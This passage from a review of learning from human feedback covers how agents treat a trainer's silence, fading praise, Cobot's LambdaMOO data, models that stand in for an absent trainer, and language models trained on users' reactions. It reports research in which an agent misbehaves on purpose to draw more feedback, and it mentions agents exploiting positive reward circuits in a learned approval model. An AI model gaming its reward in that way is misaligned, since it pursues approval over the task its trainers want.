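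Cederborg and colleagues also tried counting each silence as a label. Counting it as "good" improved learning, even for people who had been told that silence meant Pac-Man could have done better. A further test suggests that this was due to the quality of the moves in the videos, rather than to people staying silent when they approved. Labelling every move "good" worked significantly better than labelling every move "bad". The researchers had played the recorded games themselves, so the moves were much better than random, and almost any method that favoured them would have helped. In Loftin and colleagues' study, by contrast, most volunteers rewarded correct moves and ignored wrong ones, so their silence was a sign of disapproval.

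### Fatigue and inattention

A trainer's silence isn't feedback if the trainer is too tired to respond or has left the room. Bignold and colleagues cite work by Cakmak and Thomaz in which people who had to answer a stream of questions from a learning agent reported losing track of what they were teaching.

Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, tried to get more from a trainer's limited patience by changing how fast the agent moves. Sixty online participants taught a virtual dog to carry out commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". The dog learned by SABL, the method that can also use silence as evidence, and slowed down when it was unsure what to do. The time between its moves, in seconds, was

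T = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(−10(H − 0.5))),

where H = −Σ p ln p measures the dog's uncertainty and p is its estimate of the probability that each action is right. If two actions are equally likely to be right, H is 0.69 and the dog waits 1.8 seconds. If it is 99% sure of one of them, it waits about half a second.

This dog learned in fewer moves than one that always moved every half second, and in less time than one that always moved every two seconds. People taught a similar share of tasks successfully with all three dogs. They responded to a larger share of this dog's slow moves than of its fast ones, so more of their feedback came when the dog needed it. This may be only because they had more time to press a key, so it doesn't show that they recognised the dog's uncertainty. Of the participants who had a preference, 73% preferred a constant speed, mostly because they found it easier to predict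 or control.

A slower agent is no help if nobody is watching. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz designed attention-modified policy shaping (AMPS) for this case. A robot learning to put away cups could break a lot of glass if it tried new movements while its owner was out. AMPS therefore changes how the robot explores:

- While the trainer is watching, the robot chooses with equal probability between trying an action she hasn't seen in that situation and repeating one she has approved.
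- When she isn't watching, it uses only approved actions if there are any.

If no available action is of the right kind, the robot chooses by ordinary policy shaping, which combines the trainer's labels with task reward.

The researchers first tested AMPS in a simulation in which the robot had to push a cup to the edge of a table without knocking it off. The simulated trainer watched 20 of the 100 attempts, in two sessions of ten. AMPS earned 44% more reward than ordinary policy shaping over the whole run. The advantage was 26% when the trainer watched half the time and 6% when she always watched, so most of the advantage came from handling her absences better.

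With people and a real robot, the benefit was less clear. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues used the results of ten participants, who gave feedback during some attempts and sat behind a curtain during others. In the 20 laboratory attempts, the two methods did about equally well. When the researchers continued each robot's training in simulation without a trainer, AMPS earned about 14% more reward, but the difference was not statistically significant. The robot also didn't have to detect attention, because the researchers had set the periods of attention in advance.

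With AMPS, the trainer decides when to watch, so she may miss the moments when her feedback would help the robot most. In *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019) had the robot request her attention. It does so only if no action in its current situation has received more approval than disapproval and enough time has passed since its last request.

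Twelve people divided their time between teaching a robot to sort cups by colour and copying out lists of words. When the robot decided when to ask for feedback, they gave it on an average of 3.0 of the robot's 12 actions and copied 136 words, compared with 5.8 actions and 77 words when they decided for themselves. The robot learned about equally well in both cases. This is good evidence that letting the robot decide when to ask saves people time, but 12 actions are too few to show whether the robot learns more from each piece of feedback.

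### Can people tell whether their feedback helped?

A trainer could catch many of these errors if she noticed when her feedback made the agent worse. The grid experiment by Solomon and colleagues suggests that this is hard to notice. After each round, the program proposed whichever of its ready-made policies best matched the person's corrections so far.

These updates often failed to help. In the group that had to accept every update, 74% of updates improved the policy on the board where the person had made the corrections, but only 65% improved its average performance across 18 boards. A change that fixes a mistake in one place can cause others elsewhere, and a trainer who looks only at the original mistake won't see them.

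People who compared the old and new policies on the board they had corrected chose correctly in 89.8% of cases where the update improved the agent on that board. But they missed most of the updates that made the agent worse across the 18 boards. People who saw a board chosen to show how the policies differed caught most of these updates and ended up with the best agents.

But they were not more satisfied with what they had seen. People who saw their own board again rated the comparison higher for showing the effect of their feedback. Designers therefore shouldn't rely on users' satisfaction to judge whether users can spot a harmful update.

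### How far results from simulated trainers carry over

Simulated trainers are cheap and never get tired, and researchers can set their error rate exactly. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) gives scale and reproducibility as reasons for using them. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a review of algorithms, published from 2012 to 2024, that learn from people's preferences. The review found that fewer than half of the algorithms had been tested with people other than their own authors.

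Results from simulated trainers can overstate or understate how well an agent learns from people. AMPS showed a 44% gain in simulation, but only a small and uncertain one with people. In simulation, the version that asks for attention learned 11% better than one that asked at regular intervals, while using 90% less feedback, but with people it learned no better. These experiments were short, so the benefits may still exist with human trainers, but nobody had yet demonstrated them. In Cederborg and colleagues' study, the simulated results were too low because the simulated trainer recognised only one way to win.

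Some researchers now give simulated trainers human faults. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) tests its method with a simulated trainer that makes random mistakes, one that gives less weight to the later part of what it watches, and one that gives that part more weight. All three made the method perform worse. Such tests show which faults a method can tolerate, but not how common those faults are in people.

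Recent tests with people are mostly small. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, eight people rated clips of simulated robots. The raters differed considerably from one another, but the gap between human and simulated ratings was small. This is encouraging for the use of simulated ratings in tasks where people rate finished clips at their own pace, which avoids the timing problems of live feedback.

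*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) had ten experts compare robot behaviours, either in pairs or in an interface that showed them in groups. With 21 minutes of feedback for each method, the group interface produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions. If the two methods were equally good, the group interface would still do at least this well about 17% of the time.

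Bignold and colleagues suggest using records of real trainers to build more realistic simulated ones. A simulated trainer based on their own data would often respond too late, and one based on Yu and colleagues' data would have standards that drift even when the agent's behaviour stays the same.

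## What happens when the feedback stops

A trainer may give less and less feedback even though the agent is still behaving well. The good behaviour may then weaken because nobody is reinforcing it, which is called extinction. Whether the behaviour lasts depends mostly on how the agent is programmed to treat a lack of feedback.

### Cobot and its users

*Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, provides an early and detailed record of falling feedback. It describes what Cobot, a software character, learned from users of LambdaMOO between 10 May and 10 October 2000. LambdaMOO was a text-based virtual world where people talked and acted by typing commands. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held five to 20 people.

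Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could say nothing, bring up a topic in one of four ways, remark on the mood of the room, introduce two people to each other, or start a "roll call" in one of two ways. A roll call was a word game in which someone announced a feeling, such as being tired of a news story, and everyone who shared it joined in. Any user could respond by typing "reward" or "punish". Cobot also treated a hug as a weak reward and a spank as a weak punishment. The program credited all feedback to the latest action and passed some of it back to earlier ones, as reinforcement learning normally does.

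Cobot kept a separate value function for each user, which estimated how much reward each action would bring from that person. When several users were in the room, it acted on a mixture of the policies it had learned for them. This let it treat people differently and stopped a few enthusiasts from deciding how it behaved towards everybody. Separate value functions also made learning faster, which mattered because feedback was scarce. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), a fuller account of the same experiment, reports fewer than 700 training examples a month.

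Over the five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions, and users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, about 5%. The feedback came from 254 people, but 218 of them responded 20 times or fewer. The most active, "User M", responded to 594 actions, almost a fifth of the total. Cobot learned that M wanted roll calls. Its policy for M chose them with a probability of 0.99, and Cobot's behaviour shifted strongly towards them whenever M came in. For another active trainer, User S, it learned to remark on the mood of the room with a probability of 0.38, compared with 0.11 for an even choice among the nine actions.

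Even so, the average reward per action fell during the experiment. Total feedback, counting both rewards and punishments, fell too, so users were not simply becoming harsher. M and S also responded less often over time. Isbell and colleagues think that satisfied users saw no need to keep rewarding Cobot, or to punish an occasional mistake. They also mention boredom as a possible reason, since LambdaMOO's users prized novelty and could come to find a once popular feature irritating. One user, for example, seemed to dislike roll calls most when Cobot kept repeating them.

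Satisfaction is a plausible explanation for M and S, though they may also have tired of training. It is less convincing for most of the others, who had given so little feedback that Cobot's policies for them stayed close to random choice. They had little to be satisfied with and had probably lost interest. Whatever the reason, average reward was a misleading measure of progress, because it fell even as Cobot learned what its keenest trainers liked.

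*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) cites Cobot in arguing that people withdraw feedback after an agent has learned, and that a reward-maximising agent's behaviour then erodes. The Cobot papers report that feedback fell, but not that learned behaviour eroded. Cobot used a variant of a policy-gradient algorithm, and in the simplest algorithms of this kind a reward of zero leaves the policy unchanged. That may be why its preference for roll calls around M persisted with so little feedback.

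### Keeping the trainer involved

Designers can respond to falling feedback by giving the trainer a reason to continue. In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues first tested whether people stop early because they know the agent is learning and think it is already good enough. They asked 57 students to give feedback to a TAMER agent playing Tetris. They told 27 that the agent was learning from their feedback, and the other 30 that they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave about the same amount of feedback and produced equally good agents. The data favoured "no difference" over the alternatives by more than four to one, so designers apparently have nothing to gain from deceiving trainers about their role.

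The second experiment, with 79 students, tested an agent that misbehaved when feedback became rare. The agent measured how often the trainer had responded, giving most weight to the last few moves. If a trainer who had responded to every move missed one, the measured frequency dropped from 100% to 20%. The lower the frequency fell, the more likely the agent was to make a move it predicted the trainer would dislike. For comparison, some students trained an agent that always made the move with the highest predicted approval, and others trained one that misbehaved whenever a different student's feedback became rare.

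Misbehaviour did not significantly increase feedback across all the students, and agents learned significantly more when they always behaved as well as they could. Knox and colleagues then looked only at trainers whose agents had become reasonably good, since misbehaviour is hard to notice in an agent that plays badly anyway. In this group, the ten trainers whose agents reacted to them gave feedback somewhat more often than the 16 with well-behaved agents, but the difference fell short of the usual threshold for significance. The extra feedback did not produce better agents. Much of it was about bad moves, and such feedback may not help an agent choose between good ones. The trainers may also have become frustrated.

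A less irritating approach is to show the trainer how the learning is going. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) gave 51 people up to seven days to train a Tetris agent online. Sixteen saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a bar graph of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, and 19 saw a graph of how uncertain the agent was about each move. The program calculated uncertainty from how much the current board differed from the three most similar boards the trainer had already given feedback on. A trainer could therefore lower the uncertainty shown by giving feedback more often, even if the feedback was bad.

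| What the trainer saw | Feedback compared with the game alone | Lines per game after training |
|---|---|---|
| Game only | – | 927 |
| Game and past scores | 165% more | 1,242 |
| Game and uncertainty | 390% more | 645 |

Trainers who saw the uncertainty graph gave almost five times as much feedback as those who saw only the game, but their agents had the lowest average score. Li and colleagues suspect that these trainers were trying to shrink the bar on the graph instead of teaching the agent to play well. Their feedback covered a wider range of boards, including tall central stacks that a good player would avoid. The differences in feedback were statistically significant but the differences in score were not, so the study is stronger evidence about what keeps people giving feedback than about what makes a good agent.

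The same researchers then tested competition in *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2014). They put the Tetris agent on Facebook and recruited 85 people, some of whom saw a leaderboard comparing their agent with those of their friends and of everyone else using the app. People with the leaderboard trained for longer than the others, gave more feedback and ended up with better agents, though the paper reports no significance test for the improvement in play. Notifying people about their ranking further increased the average training time but did not improve the agents. People who looked at the leaderboard more often also tended to have better agents, either because competition motivated them or because people with high-ranking agents enjoyed looking.

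In LambdaMOO, Cobot could tell users how often they interacted with it and with each other, and Isbell and colleagues were surprised to find that people began competing for a higher place on its list of favourite "playmates". This sort of interest is easier to sustain in a game or a chat room than in a household robot that has already learned to load the dishwasher. Such a robot has to remember what it learned without being praised for it every day.

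### What silence does to the learner

Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0 and counts silence as a reward of 0. Its estimate for an action has reached 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the trainer then stops responding. At each silent visit the program computes

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (0 − old estimate) = 0.9 × old estimate.

After ten silent visits the estimate is 0.9 to the power 10, or about 0.35, and after 20 it is about 0.12. The task has not changed, but the program treats each silent visit as evidence that the action is worthless.

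Other learners respond differently to the same ten visits. In the table, SABL uses the settings from the earlier example, in which the trainer rewards nearly every action she thinks is right and ignores nearly every action she thinks is wrong.

| Learner | Effect of one silent visit | After ten silent visits |
|---|---|---|
| Value estimate that counts silence as 0 | Estimate falls by 10% | 1 has become 0.35 |
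| Approval model trained only on feedback | None | Prediction is still 1 |
| Approval model also trained on silent steps | Prediction falls by 10% | 1 has become 0.35 |
| COACH | None, because the program multiplies the update by 0 | Policy is unchanged |
| Advise | None, because the count of labels stays the same | Evidence is unchanged |
| SABL, expecting silence after mistakes | Odds that the action is right fall by a factor of 6.14 (0.86 / 0.14) | Odds have fallen by a factor of more than 76 million |

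An approval model can fall in either of two rows because designers have built it both ways. The original TAMER skips steps that get no feedback, while the program for Kermitbot let its predictions drift towards zero when there was none. Deep COACH is an exception to the COACH row because it relearns from stored feedback at every step, so its policy can change even while the trainer is silent.

Whether a learned behaviour lasts after feedback stops depends on whether the program treats a step without feedback as data. It does not depend on whether the method replaces the task reward, as Bahrpeyma classifies TAMER, or acts on the policy or its updates, as he classifies COACH and policy shaping. Behaviour learned through TAMER can last as well as behaviour learned through COACH.

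A falling estimate changes behaviour only if it drops below the estimate for another action. If every other action has an estimate of 0, a myopic agent that always picks the highest estimate will carry on indefinitely, because repeatedly multiplying an estimate by 0.9 never brings it to 0. But if the trainer once gave some praise to a second-best action, whose estimate is 0.5, the agent switches to that action after seven silent visits. The trainer has given no new feedback on either action, so the agent switches only because it tried the second one less recently.

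An agent that counts future praise can abandon a praised action sooner than one that counts only immediate praise. Suppose two actions both leave the agent where it is, and the trainer always gives 1 for the first and nothing for the second. With γ = 0.9, the first is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. The second is worth 9, because the agent can return to the praised action one step later. After the trainer stops giving feedback, the estimate for the first action falls by only 1% each time the agent takes it, since the estimate still includes future praise. But after 11 repetitions it is about 8.95, below the second action's 9, and the agent starts to alternate between the two. A myopic agent, which counts only immediate praise, has estimates of 1 and 0 and never switches.

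Even a learner that ignores silence can lose what the trainer taught it if it also learns from a task reward. In Advise, with C at 0.8, three "right" labels give an action odds of 64 to 1. If later task experience gives another action odds of 1,000 to 1, the combined odds favour that other action by about 16 to 1. This is an improvement if the trainer was mistaken. But if she was teaching the agent something that the task reward leaves out, such as slowing down near a child, the agent gradually learns to ignore her. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that COACH could easily be extended to learn from task reward too. That would let it improve in the trainer's absence but expose it to the same problem.

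When an agent keeps a behaviour through silence, there is also a drawback for the trainer. An owner can often stop a dog from begging by ignoring it, but ignoring a COACH agent has no effect. If the trainer no longer wants a behaviour she taught the agent, she has to come back and punish it. If the agent now does it 99% of the time, the basic version of COACH may need dozens of punishments.

### When praise weakens instead of stopping

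Praise that fades gradually can do a TAMER agent more harm than praise that ends at once. In a test MacGlashan and colleagues designed to show this, one weak reward for staying still made their TurtleBot drive forward. If the trainer had given no feedback, TAMER's estimates would not have changed and the robot would have stayed still.

Suppose the estimate for staying is 0.9 and the estimate for driving is 0.6. The trainer now gives single presses, each contributing a third of a point, and the learning rate is 0.2. Four rewards for staying lower its estimate to 0.79, 0.70, 0.62 and then 0.57, which is below the estimate for driving, so the robot drives. A trainer who followed the textbook advice to praise an action less as the learner adopts it would weaken her praise in the same way.

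MacGlashan and colleagues also saw this problem outside the test, when they trained other behaviours with TAMER. The robot tended to forget earlier lessons as it learned new ones, so the trainer had to repeat feedback she had already given. They attribute this to TAMER's assumption that each reward is a sample of a fixed quantity, which lets new feedback in a similar situation change the old estimate.

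A designer could reduce the damage by counting every burst of praise as +1, ignoring how hard or how often the trainer presses. The estimate would then stay near 1 however brief the praise became, but the trainer could no longer signal that one good action is better than another.

### Extinction and intermittent reward in animals

Animals also stop doing things that no longer bring reward, but a rat whose lever stops delivering food often presses it harder or faster before giving up. After a rest, it may start pressing again without having received any more food. Pavlov saw a similar recovery in dogs that had stopped salivating at a signal for food. Animals also usually relearn an extinguished behaviour faster than they first learned it. Extinction therefore seems to suppress what was learned without erasing it. The simple estimate above, by contrast, keeps no record of an action's earlier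 value. Once the value has fallen from 1 almost to 0, relearning takes as long as learning did.

Animals and people usually persist longer after rewards stop if they were previously rewarded only some of the time rather than every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. For example, gamblers may keep playing a slot machine that has paid nothing for 20 turns because it looks much like one that is working normally, whereas a vending machine that fails twice looks broken.

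Intermittent praise has the opposite effect on an agent that counts silence as zero, making its behaviour less durable. If the trainer praises an action every time, the agent's estimate approaches 1. If she praises it one time in five, the estimate settles around 0.2. Once she stops altogether, with a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate of 1 takes 22 visits to fall below 0.1, while an estimate of 0.2 takes only seven.

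One explanation for the effect in animals is that when rewards are intermittent, it is harder to notice that they have stopped. Suppose a learner starts with even odds that the praise has stopped for good, and gives up when the odds reach 100 to 1. If the trainer used to praise nine actions in ten, an unpraised action is ten times as likely if she has stopped as if she hasn't, so the learner gives up after two in a row. If she used to praise one in five, each unpraised action multiplies the odds by only 1/0.8, or 1.25, so the learner gives up after 21. Psychologists have proposed other explanations, including that animals learn to keep going through frustration. The decaying estimate can't support the calculation above because it keeps no record of how often this trainer normally responds.

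Animal trainers reward every correct response at first and only some of them later, to make the behaviour last. A trainer can do the same with COACH and Advise, because unrewarded repetitions do not count against the action. If an agent treats silence as a reward of zero, skipping rewards weakens the behaviour the trainer is trying to make permanent.

### Feedback as information

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues attribute lasting behaviour in people to how those people interpret praise. In their example, a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she treats his praise as a reward, sharing is worthwhile only while he is there to give it, and she should gradually stop once he leaves. If she treats it as information, she concludes that sharing is good. She learns nothing new about sharing from his absence, so she has no reason to change her mind.

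Ho and colleagues suggest that she might come to believe that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as friendship, or she might come to enjoy sharing for its own sake, which psychologists call internalisation. If she enjoys sharing, she needs no further support from her father. The belief is more fragile, and they accept that it will eventually fade if she never sees any benefit from sharing.

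Studies of children support the claim that behaviour can outlast praise. In a 2011 experiment by Cooke and others, described by Ho and colleagues, children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards ended, they still ate more of it than children who had only been offered it repeatedly. In a 1978 study by Rushton and Teachman, adults praised or scolded boys aged eight to 11 for giving away money they had won, and the effect on the boys' giving was still present two weeks later. Other studies found that four- and five-year-olds often followed their mothers' rules about toys when left alone, and that this was associated with milder and less frequent feedback.

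This evidence shows that praised behaviour can last, but it is weaker evidence of why. In the vegetable experiment, stickers had a lasting effect, as praise did, even though stickers look more like payment than information. The rewarded children may also have tasted more of the vegetable and grown to like it. The link between mild feedback and following rules could run the other way, since parents of cooperative children have less need to scold. Ho and colleagues call the evidence circumstantial, because much of it comes from research on imitation and other kinds of teaching. They also note that rewards can undermine behaviour that children already enjoy, so an outside reward does not always strengthen the motive it is meant to build.

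The argument still suggests a sensible rule for a machine, that silence from an absent trainer should not lower an estimate. TAMER, COACH and Advise all follow this rule, but they lack the daughter's other advantage because they have only a list of approved actions, not a goal. If something blocks the approved route, they have nothing to work towards. Loftin and colleagues' learner on the 15-by-15 grid comes closer to having a goal, because it used feedback to infer the trainer's intended destination. It could keep heading there after she had left, even from cells where she had never responded.

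The rule works only if the trainer is absent. When she is watching and rewards most correct actions, as many of Loftin and colleagues' volunteers did, her silence suggests that the action was wrong. The agent should therefore count silence against an action only while she is watching. An agent that can't tell whether anyone is watching has to choose between ignoring useful criticism and unlearning good behaviour.

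### A model in place of the trainer

If an agent still has a lot to learn when the trainer leaves, it needs to do more than retain what she taught it. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a program learned to imitate the trainer's feedback while she was still there, so that it could give the agent feedback after she left.

During the first stage of GUIDE, the trainer moves her mouse up and down a window beside the game to show how well the agent is doing. This gives a rating at every step, with no need to press a key. The program corrects for a fixed reaction time and adds the rating to the game's own reward:

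r = human rating + game reward.

Meanwhile, a neural network learns to predict the rating from what the agent saw and did. The program keeps one in five of the recorded attempts out of training and uses them to check the network's predictions. When the trainer leaves, the network supplies the ratings and the agent keeps learning.

Zhang and colleagues tested GUIDE with 50 people who had no experience with the tasks or the algorithms. The agents learned to bowl, to find treasure in a partly visible maze, and to catch an opponent in a similar maze. With ten minutes of human feedback, GUIDE raised the success rate by up to 30% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that untrained people can help an agent with difficult visual tasks, but the figure includes the effects of both the live trainer and the trainer's replacement.

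The replacement relies on the assumption that each combination of situation and action has one correct rating. A year later, *Pref-GUIDE* reused the recordings from these 50 people. Because their standards shifted during a session, a network trained on all the ratings at once had to learn from contradictory examples.

*Pref-GUIDE* therefore turns the ratings into comparisons. It takes ten ratings in a row, covering about five seconds, and compares every pair, which gives 45 comparisons. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, it records a tie. It then trains a reward model r to reproduce these comparisons, using the formula

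P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If A scores one point more than B, for example, the model predicts that the trainer would prefer A 73% of the time. It no longer matters if she becomes generally more or less generous during the session, because the program never directly compares ratings from the start with ratings from the end.

The method has two versions. In the individual version, each agent learns from a model of its own trainer. In the voting version, the models of all 50 trainers judge each pair, and the average of their votes becomes the label for training a new model. The agents continued from the end of the human sessions for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the two mazes.

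With the 15 people who had scored best on cognitive tests, the individual version beat GUIDE in all three games. With all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Comparisons correct for slow changes in a trainer's standards, but not for feedback that was careless from one second to the next. The voting version did best in every game, whether the agents came from the top 15 trainers or all 50. In the two mazes, it beat a detailed reward that experts had designed by hand. Pooling everyone's data to train one model worked well in bowling but did worse than voting in the mazes, where people's ratings conflicted more.

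These results show that a few minutes of feedback can support much longer training without a person. They come from three games in which the researchers could measure the agent's progress by its score. A household robot might have no such score, so the trainer would have to come back to check whether the substitute for her feedback had trained it well.

The agent can also start to behave in ways the model wasn't trained on. A network trained mostly on a beginner wandering through a maze has to extrapolate to predict how the trainer would rate an expert's shortcuts. *Pref-GUIDE* deals with changes in the trainer's standards during the session, but the model stays fixed afterwards, even if the trainer would have become stricter as the agent improved.

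A learned model of approval can also contain positive circuits, as Knox and Stone's car experiment showed, and the agent has much longer to find them once the feedback stops. A trainer watching the agent go round in circles might scold it, but the model keeps giving the same ratings on every lap. In GUIDE, the game's own reward works against such circling, but adding predicted praise to it can still change which behaviour earns the most reward.

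Another option, described in *CueLearner* (2025), is to train a second policy that imitates the teacher's advice and can guide the agent in new situations without her. The teacher indicates how an action should change instead of rating it, so this policy can suggest a better action. This avoids making predicted praise the agent's goal, but the policy still has to extrapolate from her advice to situations she never saw.

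Voting causes problems when people want different things. Everyone in the *Pref-GUIDE* games wanted the agent to find the treasure or knock down the pins, so the average of 50 opinions was a better guide than most single opinions. In LambdaMOO, voting would have made Cobot treat User M like everyone else, although most of the other users, unlike User M, had shown no particular liking for roll calls.

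## Language models trained on their users' approval and complaints

Cobot, the character in a virtual world, learned from 254 people. A chatbot can have millions of users, and most of them aren't trying to teach it. Some press a thumbs-up button or leave a heart. Others thank it, complain, ask again in different words, or give up. A developer can treat any of these as evaluative feedback on the previous reply. An abandoned conversation is the hardest to interpret, because people also leave when they have what they wanted.

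In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how common users' written reactions are in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. They had a language model sort the users' messages into types. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. In 26.5%, the user repeated a request with feedback, for example by asking for more detail, and in 4.8% the user repeated a request without adding anything. Only 1.25% contained praise.

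Most people who trained robots and game characters praised more than they scolded. But in WildChat, attempts to get a better reply outnumber praise by 21 to 1, probably because these users want an answer and aren't trying to train the model. Feedback buttons can produce even less data. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages.

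### Many users, one model

Kermitbot's trainers could see it respond to them within seconds. But a chatbot's developer combines a user's complaint with many others, trains on the batch hours or months later, and releases the new version to everyone. The user can't tell whether her feedback helped, or adjust it as the model improves.

Users also want different things. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 36% seemed to prefer concise replies and 50% preferred long, detailed ones. A model that learns one average policy from all users will disappoint many of them.

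In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor describe an unusually fast training system for Composer, the company's coding assistant. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model and tests it, all in about five hours. Even with such fresh data, the signal is so noisy that each update needs a large batch. To measure the effect, Cursor gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. With the improved version, the assistant's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

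Credit assignment also changes, since pressing one of Kermitbot's keys rated a move or two, whereas a thumbs-down may rate a 500-word reply with one wrong sentence. If the program treats the whole reply as one action, it makes the correct sentences less likely along with the wrong one. A written complaint often identifies the fault, which is one reason to learn from its content rather than just count it as −1.

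### Rewriting the reply that drew a complaint

Jin and colleagues call their approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). In its first version, the model reads its earlier reply and the user's follow-up, then writes a better reply. The researchers then train the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. The model also receives a "persona", a short description of the user's tastes that a language model writes from the user's past conversations.

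The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), reduces the quantity

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]).

Here y⁺ is the rewrite and y⁻ the original. π is the probability the model gives a whole reply, π₀ is that probability before training, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The designer chooses β, which sets how sharply the loss responds to changes in these probabilities. Before training, π equals π₀, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the rewrite ten times as likely and the original a tenth as likely, the bracket becomes log 100, or 4.6, and the loss falls to 0.49. The formula compares whole replies, but when a rewrite keeps the good parts of the original, the difference comes mostly from the parts that changed.

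The second version of RLHI handles requests that drew no complaint. The model writes 64 replies to each request, and a reward model (a program trained to score replies) rates them using the user's persona. The model then learns to prefer the highest-scoring reply to the lowest.

The researchers used 80% of WildChat for training, keeping only users with enough history and useful feedback. They replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they were training, so the users had complained about replies that Llama never gave. Llama's input included the surrounding conversation when it generated the replacements, but the new replies did not necessarily have the same faults.

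For testing, OpenAI's o3 model judged whether new replies were better than ChatGPT's originals, based partly on what it could infer about each user. The table shows how often each model won.

| Training | Without a persona at test time | With a persona |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 31.3% |
| Rewrites made without seeing the complaint | 46.3% | 47.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the complaint | 52.0% | 54.9% |
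| Reward model without personas | 47.9% | 48.4% |
| Reward model with personas | 51.3% | 52.5% |

Without personas at test time, training on guided rewrites raised the win rate by 19.5 points, while training on rewrites made without the complaint raised it by 13.8. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of single requests with no user history, the complaint made almost no difference (35.2% against 34.7%). The users' messages seem to help mainly with fitting replies to the person and conversation. Ten human judges preferred the model trained on guided rewrites to the untrained one 72.6% of the time, but they did not compare it with the model trained on unguided rewrites.

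Jin and colleagues also tried their method on mathematics. Simulated users pointed out the wrong step in each of 10,000 faulty solutions but did not correct it. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users were more reliable than real ones because human annotators had already marked the errors.

### Reading the reply again in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without both the rewrite and the reward model. Their method, SDPO (self-distillation policy optimisation), uses the user's next message to work out which parts of the reply were wrong. The model processes the same reply twice, once with the original conversation x and once with the user's next message o added as a hint. It compares the probabilities it gives to each token, which is a word or part of a word:

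Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)].

In the researchers' example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that she wanted only YES or NO. Suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6 originally, but gives it 0.06 with the objection in its input. The comma's advantage is the log of the new probability divided by the old, which is log 0.1, or −2.3. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.5 to 0.8, its advantage is +0.47. The program then makes "YES" more likely and the comma less likely. The update has the same form as COACH's, but uses the calculated advantage instead of the trainer's key press and a token instead of an action.

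This solves the credit assignment problem within a reply, provided the model understands the complaint. In the researchers' examples, a request for a more formal email gave strongly negative advantages to informal words such as "Hey". When the user changed the subject, the advantages were close to zero, so the model learned almost nothing from that message.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained signs of feedback. The conversations gave about 50,000 combinations of a conversation, a reply and the user's next message. For one model, Qwen3-8B, they repeated the training with 14,000 conversations chosen at random.

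| Test of Qwen3-8B | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but training on unselected conversations did little harm. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval and got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. When the researchers instead trained it to imitate the replies in the conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9. SDPO's gains therefore didn't come from copying those replies, many of which older models had written. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain depended on what users wrote.

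SDPO can also adapt a model to one person, which is closer to training a single robot. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual replies, the adapted model beat the original more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's tastes after 250 exchanges, the model soon reversed its behaviour. Cursor has used a related technique on Composer 2.5, a later version of its assistant, but with prepared hints instead of users' messages. For example, when the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the hint lists the available tools.

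### Asking for a reply that would earn praise

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues for keeping the words of feedback instead of reducing them to a score. The comments "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both become a score of 0.8, although they call for different improvements. Each training example starts with a comment, followed by the task and the reply that received the comment, and the model learns to produce the reply. After training, the developer puts a favourable comment in front of a new task, and the model writes the kind of reply that would earn it.

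In the ideal case, the trained model follows

P(reply | task, comment) ∝ P₀(reply | task) × P(comment | task, reply),

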